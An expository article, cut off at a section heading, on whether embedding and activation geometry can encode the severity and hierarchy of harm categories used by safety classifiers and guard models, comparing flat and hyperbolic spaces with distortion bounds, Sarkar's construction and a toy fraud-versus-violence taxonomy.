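# Can embedding geometry encode the severity and hierarchy of harms?

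## Harm categories, severity grades and the vectors that might encode them

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its output from them. Texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors, so developers of safety tools train small classifiers to label a message as harmful or harmless based on its vector.

Harm has more structure than that single split. It comes in degrees and in kinds, and broad kinds contain narrower ones, so that theft of a pension is a kind of fraud and fraud is a kind of harm. The positions of vectors might encode both severity and hierarchy. Whether they do depends partly on the geometry, because some spaces can hold arrangements that others distort, and partly on whether trained models use the room they have. A filter that registers only "harmful" treats an exaggerated refund claim and a plan for a massacre alike. *FlexGuard*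 (2026), a paper on moderation with adjustable strictness, reports that most existing moderators sort text into safe and unsafe, and that the models that do predict severity do so only after judging the text unsafe.

### Vectors, layers and probes

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word, text or image. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation system that the Singapore government runs. An OpenAI embedding model turns each message into 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier takes them as input. The embedding model stays frozen, so the classifier can use only the information already in those numbers. Its performance varied widely when the team tested it with six different embedding models. Its F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms, ranged from 44.6 to 88.1 on a benchmark of Singaporean English.

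Language models also compute vectors as they produce an answer. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called an activation. A single sentence therefore has many activations, and a property that is easy to read from the activations at one layer may be hard to read at another.

To compare two vectors u and v, one multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the dot product u·v. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity:

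cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A direction is a vector in activation space along which researchers think some concept varies. One common method takes the average activation over harmful prompts, subtracts the average over harmless ones and scales the result to length 1. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) builds a harmfulness direction this way for each of several languages and uses it to give every new prompt a harmfulness score. Another method is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation h. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b, while the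 model itself stays frozen.

Researchers often summarise such a score with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUROC only compares harmful examples with harmless ones, so a score with an AUROC of 1 can still rank the harmful examples in any order, such as placing the refund claim above the massacre.

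The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports counterexamples to the strong version, on which every feature is a direction. For example, some models lay out the days of the week in a circle. The survey finds many supporting cases for the weak version, on which some features are directions, and describes it as hard to refute.

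Two studies can both report a "harm direction" and mean different objects. One may mean the difference between two average activations, which is a displacement, and the other may mean the weights a probe uses to compute a score from an activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the two behave differently when the coordinates change. For example, if activations have two entries and the first is multiplied by ten, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but the probe weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to keep the scores the same. The cosine similarity between the two vectors then drops from 1 to about 0.2. At some points inside a language model, such as the query and key vectors of its attention mechanism, the design permits rescalings of this sort with no effect on the output, so a cosine measured there depends on an arbitrary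 choice of coordinates.

### Harm taxonomies

A harm taxonomy is a set of harm categories arranged in levels from general to specific. Guard models, which screen the prompts and responses of other models, usually come with one. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model from Ant Group whose taxonomy has three levels, with 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 fine-grained risk types. One dimension and one category are for benign content, leaving 7 dimensions and 26 categories of harm. For example, economic and financial crimes fall under non-violent crime, which falls under real-world crime and public safety. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a guard model from Alibaba, adopts a four-level taxonomy from an earlier benchmark, with 9 dimensions and 28 categories. Some taxonomies have only two levels, such as the one in *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues,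 2025), which has 11 topics and 60 sub-topics. All three taxonomies have few levels, and most of their size comes from the number of categories within each level.

The YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard harm taxonomies are only approximately trees. In a tree, every category has exactly one parent, but these taxonomies place some identical or closely related harms under two. YuFeng-XGuard lists fraud under property infringement and financial fraud under economic crimes. It also puts sexual material involving children under both pornographic contraband, in the crime dimension, and abuse and exploitation of minors, in a separate dimension. SingGuard lists riot planning as a violent crime and riots as political unrest.

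Anyone turning a taxonomy into distances has to decide whether to merge duplicate entries such as the riots. If the two entries stay separate, the shortest route from violent crime to political unrest goes up to the root and back down, which takes four steps. Merging them into one category with two parents shortens the route to two steps but creates a loop. The taxonomy is then no longer a tree, so guarantees that a method embeds trees well don't cover it.

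A single message can also belong to several categories at once. Tan and colleagues handle this with six parallel category outputs, so a text can trigger several or none, and a seventh output that labels it safe or unsafe. A strict hierarchy would force the outputs to agree, since anything hateful is also unsafe, but here about 4% of examples get inconsistent verdicts. The team kept the seventh output anyway because it raised overall accuracy.

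Harm taxonomies are also policies that can change. Both SingGuard and YuFeng-XGuard let an operator rewrite the categories at run time, and their developers trained them on examples in which the same content gets a different label under a different rule. Labels were inconsistent even before any such rewriting. When the Alibaba team relabelled data from many public sources, it found samples that flipped between safe and unsafe, and removed some of the data for that reason. There is therefore no single hierarchy of harms for a model to discover, and any claim that a space encodes "the" hierarchy has to name the taxonomy.

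*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes each prompt by a category (possibly none) and a severity level, which a policy then maps to safe or unsafe. For instance, a historical remark about discrimination against women belongs to the category "violence and hate", but at low severity, and the paper's policy classifies it as safe. The binary target that most classifiers learn therefore reduces category and severity to a single label, in a way that depends on the policy.

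### Severity scales

Severity is how bad a harm is. It differs from how likely the harm is, and from a classifier's confidence that a harm is present. Some existing rating scales do not separate the three.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial, safe answers where earlier models refused. A reasoning model grades the harmfulness of each response as negligible, low, moderate or high. Its instructions tell it to identify the kind of harm, consider how likely and how severe the harm could be, and then output one number from 0 to 3. A response counts as "high" if its worst case is very severe or if a moderate harm is very likely, so someone who sees only the grade cannot tell which applied.

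The grades are still useful because they show differences that a count of failures would not. Among responses that the OpenAI graders had already marked unsafe on biology-related prompts, 42.7% of those from the older model o3 were of moderate or high harmfulness, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, keep likelihood out. Their benchmark of 3,801 pairs of images and text rates the intent behind each request from 0 to 10:

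- 0 means no harm.
- 1 to 3 means minor and reversible harm.
- 4 to 6 means irreversible harm that kills nobody.
- 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm.

A request for instructions on developing a nuclear weapon gets a 10, and a question about improper ways to make easy money in a bar gets a 3. Disguising the request does not change its grade, because the scale measures the consequences of the intent, and separate labels record how visible that intent is. The grade also stays at 10 if the model refuses to help with the weapon. OpenAI's scale applies "severity" to the model's answer instead, so it would rate the refusal as negligible.

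*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the safety of a language model's advice depends on who receives it. Three models gave advice on health and money, and another model rated the advice from 1 to 7, with 7 the safest, by combining the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the safeguards in the response. The team then repeated the rating with a profile of the user attached. For highly vulnerable users, the score of the same advice fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). The team acknowledges that the size of the drop depends on the rating prompt and the rating model, but the drop appeared for all three advice-giving models and in both domains. If the severity of a text depends on who reads it, no function of the text's embedding can give the right severity for every reader, because the embedding is the same for all of them.

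Language models assign most of these grades. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared it with 35 human annotators, who each labelled 20 samples. The model agreed with the human majority on the severity level of requests in 93.89% of cases. For the harmfulness of responses, the researchers converted the model's scores to rankings and checked which of two responses was worse, to reduce the bias that arises when raters pick absolute numbers. Kempermann and colleagues had no large-scale human check. Yin and colleagues had experts label the 988 examples in their test set, but in the training set each response's grade is the one its generator was built to produce.

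A written rubric does not fully control a grader of this kind. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 language models as safety judges and found that, when the instructions redefined what counts as unsafe, the models mostly kept applying the boundary they had learned in training. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people disagree about how harmful a prompt is, as the PluriHarms dataset shows.

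The scale determines whether the same grade means the same thing in different categories. Yin and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of their 11 topics, with levels 0 to 4. For invasion of privacy, general discussion is level 1, general instruction level 2, detailed instruction level 3 and directly actionable instruction level 4. Seven shared considerations, such as intention and the number of people affected, guided all the rubrics, so the levels are not arbitrary. But the scheme gives no way to tell whether profanity at level 4 is worse than weapons advice at level 2. Shi and colleagues instead use one 0 to 10 scale for every category. Because its top tier requires death or catastrophe, an ordinary fraud can hardly score above 6, however many people it ruins. That ranking may be right, but it is a strong moral assumption built into the data, and a probe trained on those grades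 will learn it.

### Kinds of order

Severity grades put harms in an order, which can be of several kinds. In a total order, such as that of the whole numbers, one of any two different items always ranks higher. An order with ties also lets items share a rank. Every graded dataset has this kind of order. For example, when thousands of responses are sorted into four grades, many get the same grade. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking at all, which differs from a tie, where two harms have been judged equally severe. Rubrics written topic by topic produce a partial order because they rank harms within each topic but not across topics.

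A taxonomy is also a partial order, but it orders categories by implication. Pension theft lies below fraud, and fraud lies below harm, because the specific category implies the general one. Fraud and violence are incomparable because neither implies the other.

A severity direction gives every text a single number, so it will rank profanity against weapons advice even if the grades it was derived from don't support that ranking. Some pairs can be left unranked only if each item has at least two numbers, such as severity and likelihood, and one harm counts as worse than another only when it is at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Under that rule, an implausible plan for a pandemic and a routine scam that usually works can't be ranked unless someone combines the two numbers into one, as the OpenAI grader does.

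Severity grades also give an order without specifying the spacing, so the gap between 1 and 2 may not equal the gap between 2 and 3. The average severity that Shi and colleagues compute for each model they test treats these gaps as equal, as does a probe that predicts the grade by ordinary regression.

### A toy example

A small invented taxonomy keeps hierarchy and severity apart. The root, harm, splits into fraud and violence, and each of these has two leaves.

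| Leaf | Branch | Steps from the root | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refund claim | Fraud | 2 | 1 |
| Threatening message | Violence | 2 | 2 |
| Theft of a pension | Fraud | 2 | 3 |
| Mass-casualty attack | Violence | 2 | 4 |

All four leaves have the same depth, so depth carries no information about severity. Hyperbolic embeddings, which place items in a curved space, commonly represent depth as distance from the centre. An embedding can represent depth perfectly and still put the refund claim and the mass-casualty attack at the same distance from the centre.

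Going down the table, the branches alternate: fraud, violence, fraud, violence. Leaves that share a parent are therefore always two grades apart. If we place the leaves on a line by severity, no single cut point separates fraud from violence. Adding a second axis solves this. We can put fraud at −1 and violence at +1 on a horizontal axis and use a vertical axis for severity, so that each leaf's position shows both its branch and its grade.

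Straight-line distances in that picture mix the kind of harm with its severity. In the tree, the refund claim is two steps from the pension theft and four steps from either violent act. In the plane, it is 2 units from the pension theft, about 2.2 from the threat and about 3.6 from the attack. The two violent acts are no longer equally far from the refund claim because they differ in severity. Both structures can still be read from the plane by looking at each axis separately.

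The example also makes two simplifications. First, it grades fraud and violence on a common scale. With separate rubrics, one could still rank the pension theft above the refund claim and the attack above the threat, but could not compare the severity of the pension theft with that of the threat. Second, it gives no severity grades to the branches themselves. Fraud contains a 1 and a 3, so whoever builds the data has to choose whether to grade "fraud" by its worst case, its average or its most common case. Real messages also have the cross-links described earlier, such as when a threatening message demands money and so belongs to both branches.

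### Three tests of faithfulness

We call an embedding *faithful* to a structure if it passes three tests. The space must be able to represent the structure, a probe must be able to recover it from the model's vectors on new data, and changing it inside the model must change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

Whether a space can hold a structure is a mathematical question that one can answer without training a model. For the toy example, two flat dimensions are enough if the requirement is a clean reading along axes, but one dimension is not. The same two-dimensional picture reproduces the tree's distances poorly, so the answer depends on the requirement as much as on the space.

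Whether a probe can recover severity from embeddings is an experimental question, and the hard part is testing it on new data. Lee and colleagues recall that word embeddings once seemed to solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" by addition and subtraction. One well-known set of embeddings, GloVe, reached 75% on the analogy tests of the time but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. Severity datasets can also make a probe look better than it is. In MME-Safety, GPT-4o graded only a little over a fifth of the items directly. The rest are disguised versions of the same requests and inherited their grades. If a researcher splits such a dataset at random, the same intent appears with the same grade in both the training and test data, so the probe can score well by recognising the request rather than its severity.

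A probe can also fail when the model does encode the information, because the labels may not match how the model represents it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were changed to whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Similarly, a model might represent severity and likelihood separately, and a probe for a grade that combines them might then do badly. For this reason, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it names the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

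A probe alone cannot satisfy the test of use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses in which neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation. An internal state may carry information about something, it may carry that information in a format that a later stage could use, or the system may actually use the information, so that the state has a causal effect on what the system does. Linear decodability is the usual proxy for a usable format, so a decoding result is evidence about the format but does not show whether the system uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that makes the same distinction, requiring both that activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task.

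Researchers test whether a model uses encoded information by changing an activation partway through the computation and observing the output. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* separates two uses of its harmfulness direction. It uses the score along the direction to test whether harmfulness is decodable, and it adds or removes the direction to test whether this affects refusal. Yao and colleagues point out that the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of projecting it out (deleting whatever part of the activation lies along it) depends only on where it points. Success with one intervention is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

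In the toy example, a convincing intervention would change only the severity the model responds to. Suppose a researcher moves the activation for a request to help steal a pension along the supposed severity direction, from 3 to 1. The model should respond as it would to a false refund claim, perhaps with a mild warning instead of a firm refusal, but still treat the request as fraud. If its response brings up violence, the direction encodes more than severity. If the probe's reading drops to 1 but the refusal stays as firm as before, the grade was readable from the activation but the model did not use it, at least at that layer and for that decision.

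## How well flat and curved spaces can hold a tree

In a harm taxonomy, the distance between two categories is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other. It is natural to want the distances between an embedding's vectors to match those step counts. Hardly any tree can be embedded in flat space with an exact match, which is the usual argument for curved space. The size of the mismatch depends on the number of dimensions, and on whether we need the step counts themselves or only something from which we can compute them.

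### Distortion in the smallest case

Distortion measures the mismatch. Matoušek and Sidiropoulos (2008), in *Inapproximability for metric embeddings into R^d*, define it as the smallest number D ≥ 1 for which some scaling factor α satisfies

α·ρ(x, y) ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ D·α·ρ(x, y)

for every pair of points x and y. Here ρ is the distance in the tree and f(x) is the vector for x. The factor α makes the choice of units irrelevant, and D = 1 means that the embedding is exact apart from scale.

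A chain of nodes fits on a line with D = 1. The smallest tree that doesn't fit in flat space with D = 1 is a centre with three leaves, each at distance 1 from it. Any two leaves should be 2 apart, because the path between them runs through the centre. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) explains why this is impossible in any number of dimensions. If two leaves are each 1 from the centre and 2 from each other, the centre must be the midpoint between them, so the second leaf is exactly opposite the first. The third leaf must be there too, so the second and third leaves coincide when they should be 2 apart. The toy harm tree contains this shape, since fraud has three neighbours: the root, the refund claim and the pension theft.

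The best compromise places the three leaves at 120° to each other in a plane. They are then √3 ≈ 1.73 apart instead of 2, so the distortion is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15. Extra dimensions don't reduce the distortion.

With more leaves, extra dimensions help, but only up to a limit. Among any k vectors of length 1, at least one pair has a dot product of −1/(k − 1) or more. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2u·v, so the closest pair of leaves is at most √(2k/(k − 1)) apart. Dividing this by 2, the distance between leaves in the tree, gives a ratio that falls from 0.87 for three leaves towards 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 as the number of leaves grows. The leaves can reach this bound in k − 1 dimensions by forming a regular simplex, which generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron to higher dimensions. With enough dimensions, a star with any number of leaves therefore has a distortion below √2 ≈ 1.41.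 In a plane, the distortion is far higher when there are many leaves, because they crowd together.

### Distances in hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature. Its version of the law of cosines, which Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, use to build their embeddings, gives the distance d between two leaves at distance L from the centre, with an angle θ between them:

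cosh d = cosh²L − sinh²L · cos θ

For three leaves, θ is 120° and the correct distance is 2L. At L = 1 the formula gives d ≈ 1.79, a ratio of 0.89, which is barely better than in the flat plane. At L = 5 it gives d ≈ 9.71, a ratio of 0.97.

The improvement comes from making the figure larger. For large L, the distance d between two leaves is close to 2L + 2 ln sin(θ/2). With θ = 120°, the second term is about −0.29, so d falls short of the correct length, 2L, by about 0.29. This shortfall stays nearly constant as the edges grow, so the relative error shrinks. In flat space, doubling every edge also doubles the error, so the relative error stays the same.

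The next table gives the ratio of actual to correct distance for the closest pair of leaves. In both planes the leaves are equally spaced on a circle.

| Leaves | Flat plane | Flat space, enough dimensions | Hyperbolic plane, L = 5 | Hyperbolic plane, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

A hyperbolic plane with edges of length 5 holds a tree with 100 leaves less well than a flat space with 99 dimensions does. Curvature helps only if the edges are long enough for the number of branches.

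To compute with hyperbolic space, one needs coordinates. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, a survey, describe the two systems in common use. The Poincaré ball consists of all vectors of length less than 1, with the distance

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)) )

The denominator approaches zero near the edge of the ball, so small gaps there represent large distances, and the edge itself is infinitely far from the centre. Points at hyperbolic distances of 1, 5 and 10 from the centre have Euclidean lengths of 0.46, 0.987 and 0.9999.

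The Lorentz model uses one more coordinate. Its points satisfy x₀² − x₁² − … − xₙ² = 1 with x₀ > 0, and the distance is

d(x, y) = arcosh( x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − xₙyₙ )

The Lorentz and Poincaré models describe the same space. Dividing a Lorentz point's coordinates x₁ to xₙ by 1 + x₀ gives the corresponding Poincaré point. The choice between them affects only rounding errors and training.

Trees fit hyperbolic space because its circles grow exponentially with radius, just as the number of nodes in a tree grows exponentially with depth. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) gives the circumference of a hyperbolic circle of radius r as 2π sinh r and its area as 2π(cosh r − 1). At radius 10, the circumference is about 69,000, compared with 63 in the flat plane. If every node in a tree has two children, level 20 has about a million nodes, and a flat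 circle of radius 20 has a circumference of only 126 on which to place them.

### Sarkar's construction

Exponential growth suggests that there is enough room, and a method that Sarkar published in 2011 shows how to use it. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, set it out as an algorithm that places a whole tree in the hyperbolic plane without any training:

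1. Choose an edge length τ, put the root at the centre of the disk and space its children equally on a circle of hyperbolic radius τ.
2. Take a node whose position is known. Reflect the whole plane so that this node moves to the centre, and note the direction in which its parent now lies.
3. Place the node's children on a circle of radius τ around it. Parent and children together divide the circle equally, so a node with two children and a parent has them at 120° to each other.
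4. Reflect the plane back and repeat the procedure for each child.

Hyperbolic reflections preserve distances, so every child is exactly τ from its parent. Dividing all distances by τ recovers the original scale. The running time grows linearly with the number of nodes.

The edge length controls the quality. De Sa and colleagues report that the distortion is at most 1 + ε if

τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(deg / (π/2))

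where deg is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Any tree therefore fits into two hyperbolic dimensions with a distortion as close to 1 as one likes. The formula is cautious. For the toy harm tree, where deg is 3, a distortion of 1.1 calls for edges of length 14.2, but working out the distances directly shows that 1.6 is enough.

The layout also keeps branches apart. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) generalises the construction and shows that the descendants of different siblings lie in nearly disjoint cones. A margin separates the cones, so a classifier can tell the branches apart without its output changing abruptly.

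The guarantee covers only trees. Merging the two riot entries in SingGuard's taxonomy would create a loop of six edges, so the guarantee would no longer apply. To embed a graph with loops, De Sa and colleagues first approximate it with a tree and then embed the tree. Cutting one edge of the loop increases the distance between that edge's endpoints from 1 to 5, although adding extra nodes to the tree can reduce the distortion. A flat plane can hold the same loop, drawn as a regular hexagon, with a distortion of 1.5.

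### The price in numerical precision

Long edges push points towards the boundary of the Poincaré ball, where they are hard to distinguish numerically. Storing a point at distance d from the centre takes enough digits to distinguish the length of its coordinate vector from 1. De Sa and colleagues calculate that this takes about d bits, whereas flat space needs only about log d. The number of bits needed to cover the space within distance d is proportional to d in any model of the space, because the volume grows exponentially with d and a format with b bits can distinguish only 2^b points.

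Sarkar's construction therefore needs on the order of (ℓ/ε)·log(deg) bits, where ℓ is the length of the longest path in the tree. De Sa and colleagues also construct trees for which every embedding in the hyperbolic plane needs that many. Because the number of bits grows linearly with path length but only logarithmically with the number of neighbours, broad trees need fewer bits than deep ones. Harm taxonomies are broad and shallow, so they need relatively few.

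Ordinary computer arithmetic limits the radius of a hyperbolic embedding. According to *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* (2022), the Poincaré ball represents points correctly only up to a distance of about 38 from the centre. Beyond that, in standard 64-bit arithmetic, a point's length rounds to 1 and the point lands on the boundary, where the distance formula fails. In the Lorentz model, points beyond about 19 no longer satisfy the defining equation exactly, but the computer can still work with them. Neural networks often use shorter number formats, which lower the limit. *sHGCN* (2025) shows that with 16-bit numbers, the usual map from flat vectors into hyperbolic space sends every vector longer than 5 to the boundary.

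These limits matter even for a small taxonomy. The BingoGuard taxonomy of Yin and colleagues has 11 topics below the root. In the hyperbolic plane, neighbouring topics come within 10% of their correct distance only if the edges are about 12.7 long, which puts some sub-topics at a distance of about 25 from the centre. In 64-bit arithmetic, the Poincaré ball can represent points that far out, but the Lorentz model can't do so accurately.

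Adding a few dimensions allows shorter edges, because it leaves more room for wide angles. In ten dimensions the 11 topics can all be 96° apart, and edges of length 3 achieve the same 10%. De Sa and colleagues generalise Sarkar's method to more dimensions and find that going from two to ten cuts the precision needed for WordNet, a large hierarchy of word meanings, from almost 500 bits to 32. However, *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025) notes that once the number of dimensions exceeds about log(deg) + 1, adding more no longer allows shorter edges.

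### What flat space can do with unlimited dimensions

The three-leaf star proves that not every tree can be embedded in Euclidean space with distortion close to 1. *Trees and Markov convexity* (Lee, Naor and Peres, 2007) recounts two results that settle how large the distortion can get. Bourgain proved in 1986 that a complete binary tree of depth h, in which every node above the bottom level has two children, needs a distortion of order √(log h). Such a tree has n ≈ 2^h nodes, so this bound is of order √(log log n). Matoušek proved in 1999 that a distortion of this order is enough for every tree with n nodes.

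This function grows very slowly. Between a hundred nodes and a billion, √(ln ln n) rises from 1.24 to 1.74, while ln n rises from 4.6 to 20.7. The bounds hold up to constant factors, so these figures show rates of growth, not actual distortions.

Lee, Naor and Peres also explain why the distortion has to grow as the tree gets deeper. Suppose a walker starts at the root of a deep binary tree and steps down to a random child each time. At some point a second walker splits off, and the two continue independently for 2^k steps. Half the time they choose different children at the first step and end up 2·2^k apart, so the average squared distance between them, divided by the square of 2^k, is at least 2. This is true for splits of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and a tree of depth h has room for about log h such scales. In Euclidean space, the sum of these ratios over all scales can't exceed a constant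 times the average squared length of a single step, however the walkers move. An embedding with distortion D can reduce the sum relative to the squared step length by at most a factor of D², so D² has to grow at least in proportion to log h.

A short construction shows that regular trees need no more than this. It gives each edge of the tree its own axis. If an edge e is on the path from the root to a node v, then v's coordinate on e's axis is √s, where s is the number of edges from e down to v, including e. The node's coordinates are zero on the axes of edges not on its path.

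- **Neighbours stay close.** Moving from a node to its child changes one coordinate from 0 to 1 and changes each earlier one from √s to √(s + 1). The square of the latter change is at most 1/(4s). Adding these up over a depth of h gives a squared distance of at most 1.25 + 0.25 ln h.
- **Distant nodes stay apart.** Suppose two nodes are a and b steps below their closest common ancestor. On the axes below that ancestor, their squared coordinates add up to at least (a² + b²)/2, which is at least (a + b)²/4. The vectors are therefore at least half the tree distance apart.

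Together these give a distortion of at most √(5 + ln h). For a complete binary tree of depth 20, with about two million nodes, this bound is 2.8. Matoušek's proof assigns axes to whole stretches of path instead of single edges, because some trees have almost as many levels as nodes.

Some machine-learning papers give a much higher figure for the distortion of trees in flat space. *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space* (Weber, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) states that trees need a distortion of order log n in Euclidean space of any dimension. That is the correct rate for finite metric spaces in general, and some graphs do need it, but trees do not. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (Popescu, 2026) gives bounds of order log n for arbitrary graphs and √(log log n) for trees. *GeoDM* (2025) claims a lower bound of order √(log n) for regular trees, or equivalently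 √h. The construction above contradicts this too, since √(5 + ln h) grows more slowly than any multiple of √h. The usual claim about hyperbolic space remains correct, but with many dimensions the gap between the two spaces is far smaller than *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space* and *GeoDM* suggest.

### What flat space can do with few dimensions

With a fixed number of dimensions the picture changes. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003), in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees*, use an argument about volume to show how crowding forces distortion. Take a star with m leaves and scale the embedding so that no distance shrinks. The leaves are then at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them don't overlap. Every leaf is also within D of the centre, so all the balls fit inside a ball of radius D + 1. In d dimensions, comparing volumes gives m ≤ (D + 1)^d, or

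D ≥ m^(1/d) − 1

In a fixed dimension, distortion grows as a power of the number of nodes. For a tree with 100 leaves, the distortion is at least 9 in a plane and at least 3.6 in three dimensions. With 10,000 leaves, it is at least 99 in a plane.

The known upper bounds are close to this. Babilon and colleagues prove that every tree with edges of length 1 fits into the plane with distortion of order √n, which matches the bound for the star. For trees with edges of any length, Gupta had earlier proved a bound of order n^(1/(d−1)) in d dimensions.

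Hyperbolic space has its large advantage in this setting, because Sarkar's construction achieves a distortion near 1 in two dimensions for any n. The advantage shrinks quickly as d grows. For 100 leaves in ten dimensions, the volume bound is already below 1, so it no longer constrains the distortion, and the milder limit of √2 applies instead.

### Squared distances hold a tree exactly

All of these bounds apply when straight-line distance is meant to equal tree distance. If squared distance is meant to equal tree distance instead, flat space can hold every tree with no error. The construction gives each edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, and represents a node as the sum of the vectors on its path from the root.

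*Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) works through a tree with three leaves and derives the result from Pythagoras' theorem. Two nodes share the edges above their closest common ancestor, and these cancel when we subtract one node's vector from the other's. Each remaining edge adds 1 to the squared distance. If the edges have different lengths, we can scale each edge's vector by the square root of its length, so that each remaining edge adds its length instead. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) uses the same principle for ensembles of decision trees, with one coordinate for each node.

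The toy harm tree has six edges, so it needs six axes. We can name each axis after the category at the lower end of its edge.

| Category | Fraud | Violence | Refund | Threat | Pension | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (root) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False refund claim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threatening message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
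| Theft of a pension | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mass-casualty attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The refund claim and the pension theft differ in two coordinates, so their squared distance is 2, which is the number of steps between them in the tree. The refund claim and the mass-casualty attack differ in four coordinates, so their squared distance is 4, and they are four steps apart. A node's squared length equals its depth, which is 1 for fraud and 2 for the refund claim.

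The straight-line distances are the square roots of the tree distances, so they are too short for distant pairs. In the toy tree, they range from 1 to 2 while the tree distances range from 1 to 4, a distortion of 2. Taking square roots preserves the order of the distances, so a search for a category's nearest neighbours gives the same answer as in the tree. Squaring a straight-line distance recovers the step count.

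*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* shows that the exponent can't be lower than 2 in general. If a smaller power of the embedding distance had to equal the tree distance, the leaves of a star would all be at distance 1 from the centre but more than √2 from each other, which is impossible for a large enough star.

*Hyperbolic Distance Matrices* (2020) compares hyperbolic and Euclidean embeddings of random trees with edge lengths between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic embeddings have a smaller average error, even though the Euclidean ones can use any number of dimensions. But this result depends on the choice of target. The Euclidean method fits squared distances to squared tree distances, which amounts to matching the plain distances. If it had fitted squared distances to the tree distances themselves, the orthogonal construction would have brought the Euclidean error to zero.

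Distance in a flat space can also be measured as city-block distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates without squaring them. The survey *Finite metric spaces* notes that every tree embeds exactly under this distance. The table above is an example of such an embedding. The refund claim and the attack differ by 1 in four coordinates, so the distance between them is 4. The difficulty with trees therefore comes from using straight-line distance, not from a lack of curvature.

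### Severity needs only a line

A line can represent severity without this problem. Suppose a dataset sorts a finite number of texts into ordered grades. If each text is placed on a line at the number of its grade, worse texts lie further along and texts with the same grade share a point, so the line preserves the whole order. If the sizes of the gaps between grades also matter, the points can be spaced to match them exactly, which gives a distortion of 1 between grades.

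Flat and hyperbolic spaces can both hold a severity scale exactly, because distances along a straight path through hyperbolic space are the same as those on an ordinary number line. In hyperbolic space, however, a long scale reaches far from the centre and needs numerical precision in proportion to its length. If distance from the centre already represents depth in the tree, severity also needs a different coordinate, as the toy tree showed.

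In flat space, one can add a seventh axis for severity to the six axes of the toy tree. The first six still give the exact step counts, and the seventh gives the severity grade. Distances over all seven axes combine step count and severity, as in the earlier two-dimensional picture. The squared distance between the refund claim and the attack, for example, becomes 4 + 3² = 13.

A linear probe could even recover the four leaf grades without the seventh axis. With the weights (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4), it returns 1 for the refund claim, 2 for the threat, 3 for the pension theft and 4 for the attack. Other weights would return any other four grades, including absurd ones. It is therefore close to trivial that a space with that many axes per item can hold a severity order.

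### How many dimensions a language model has

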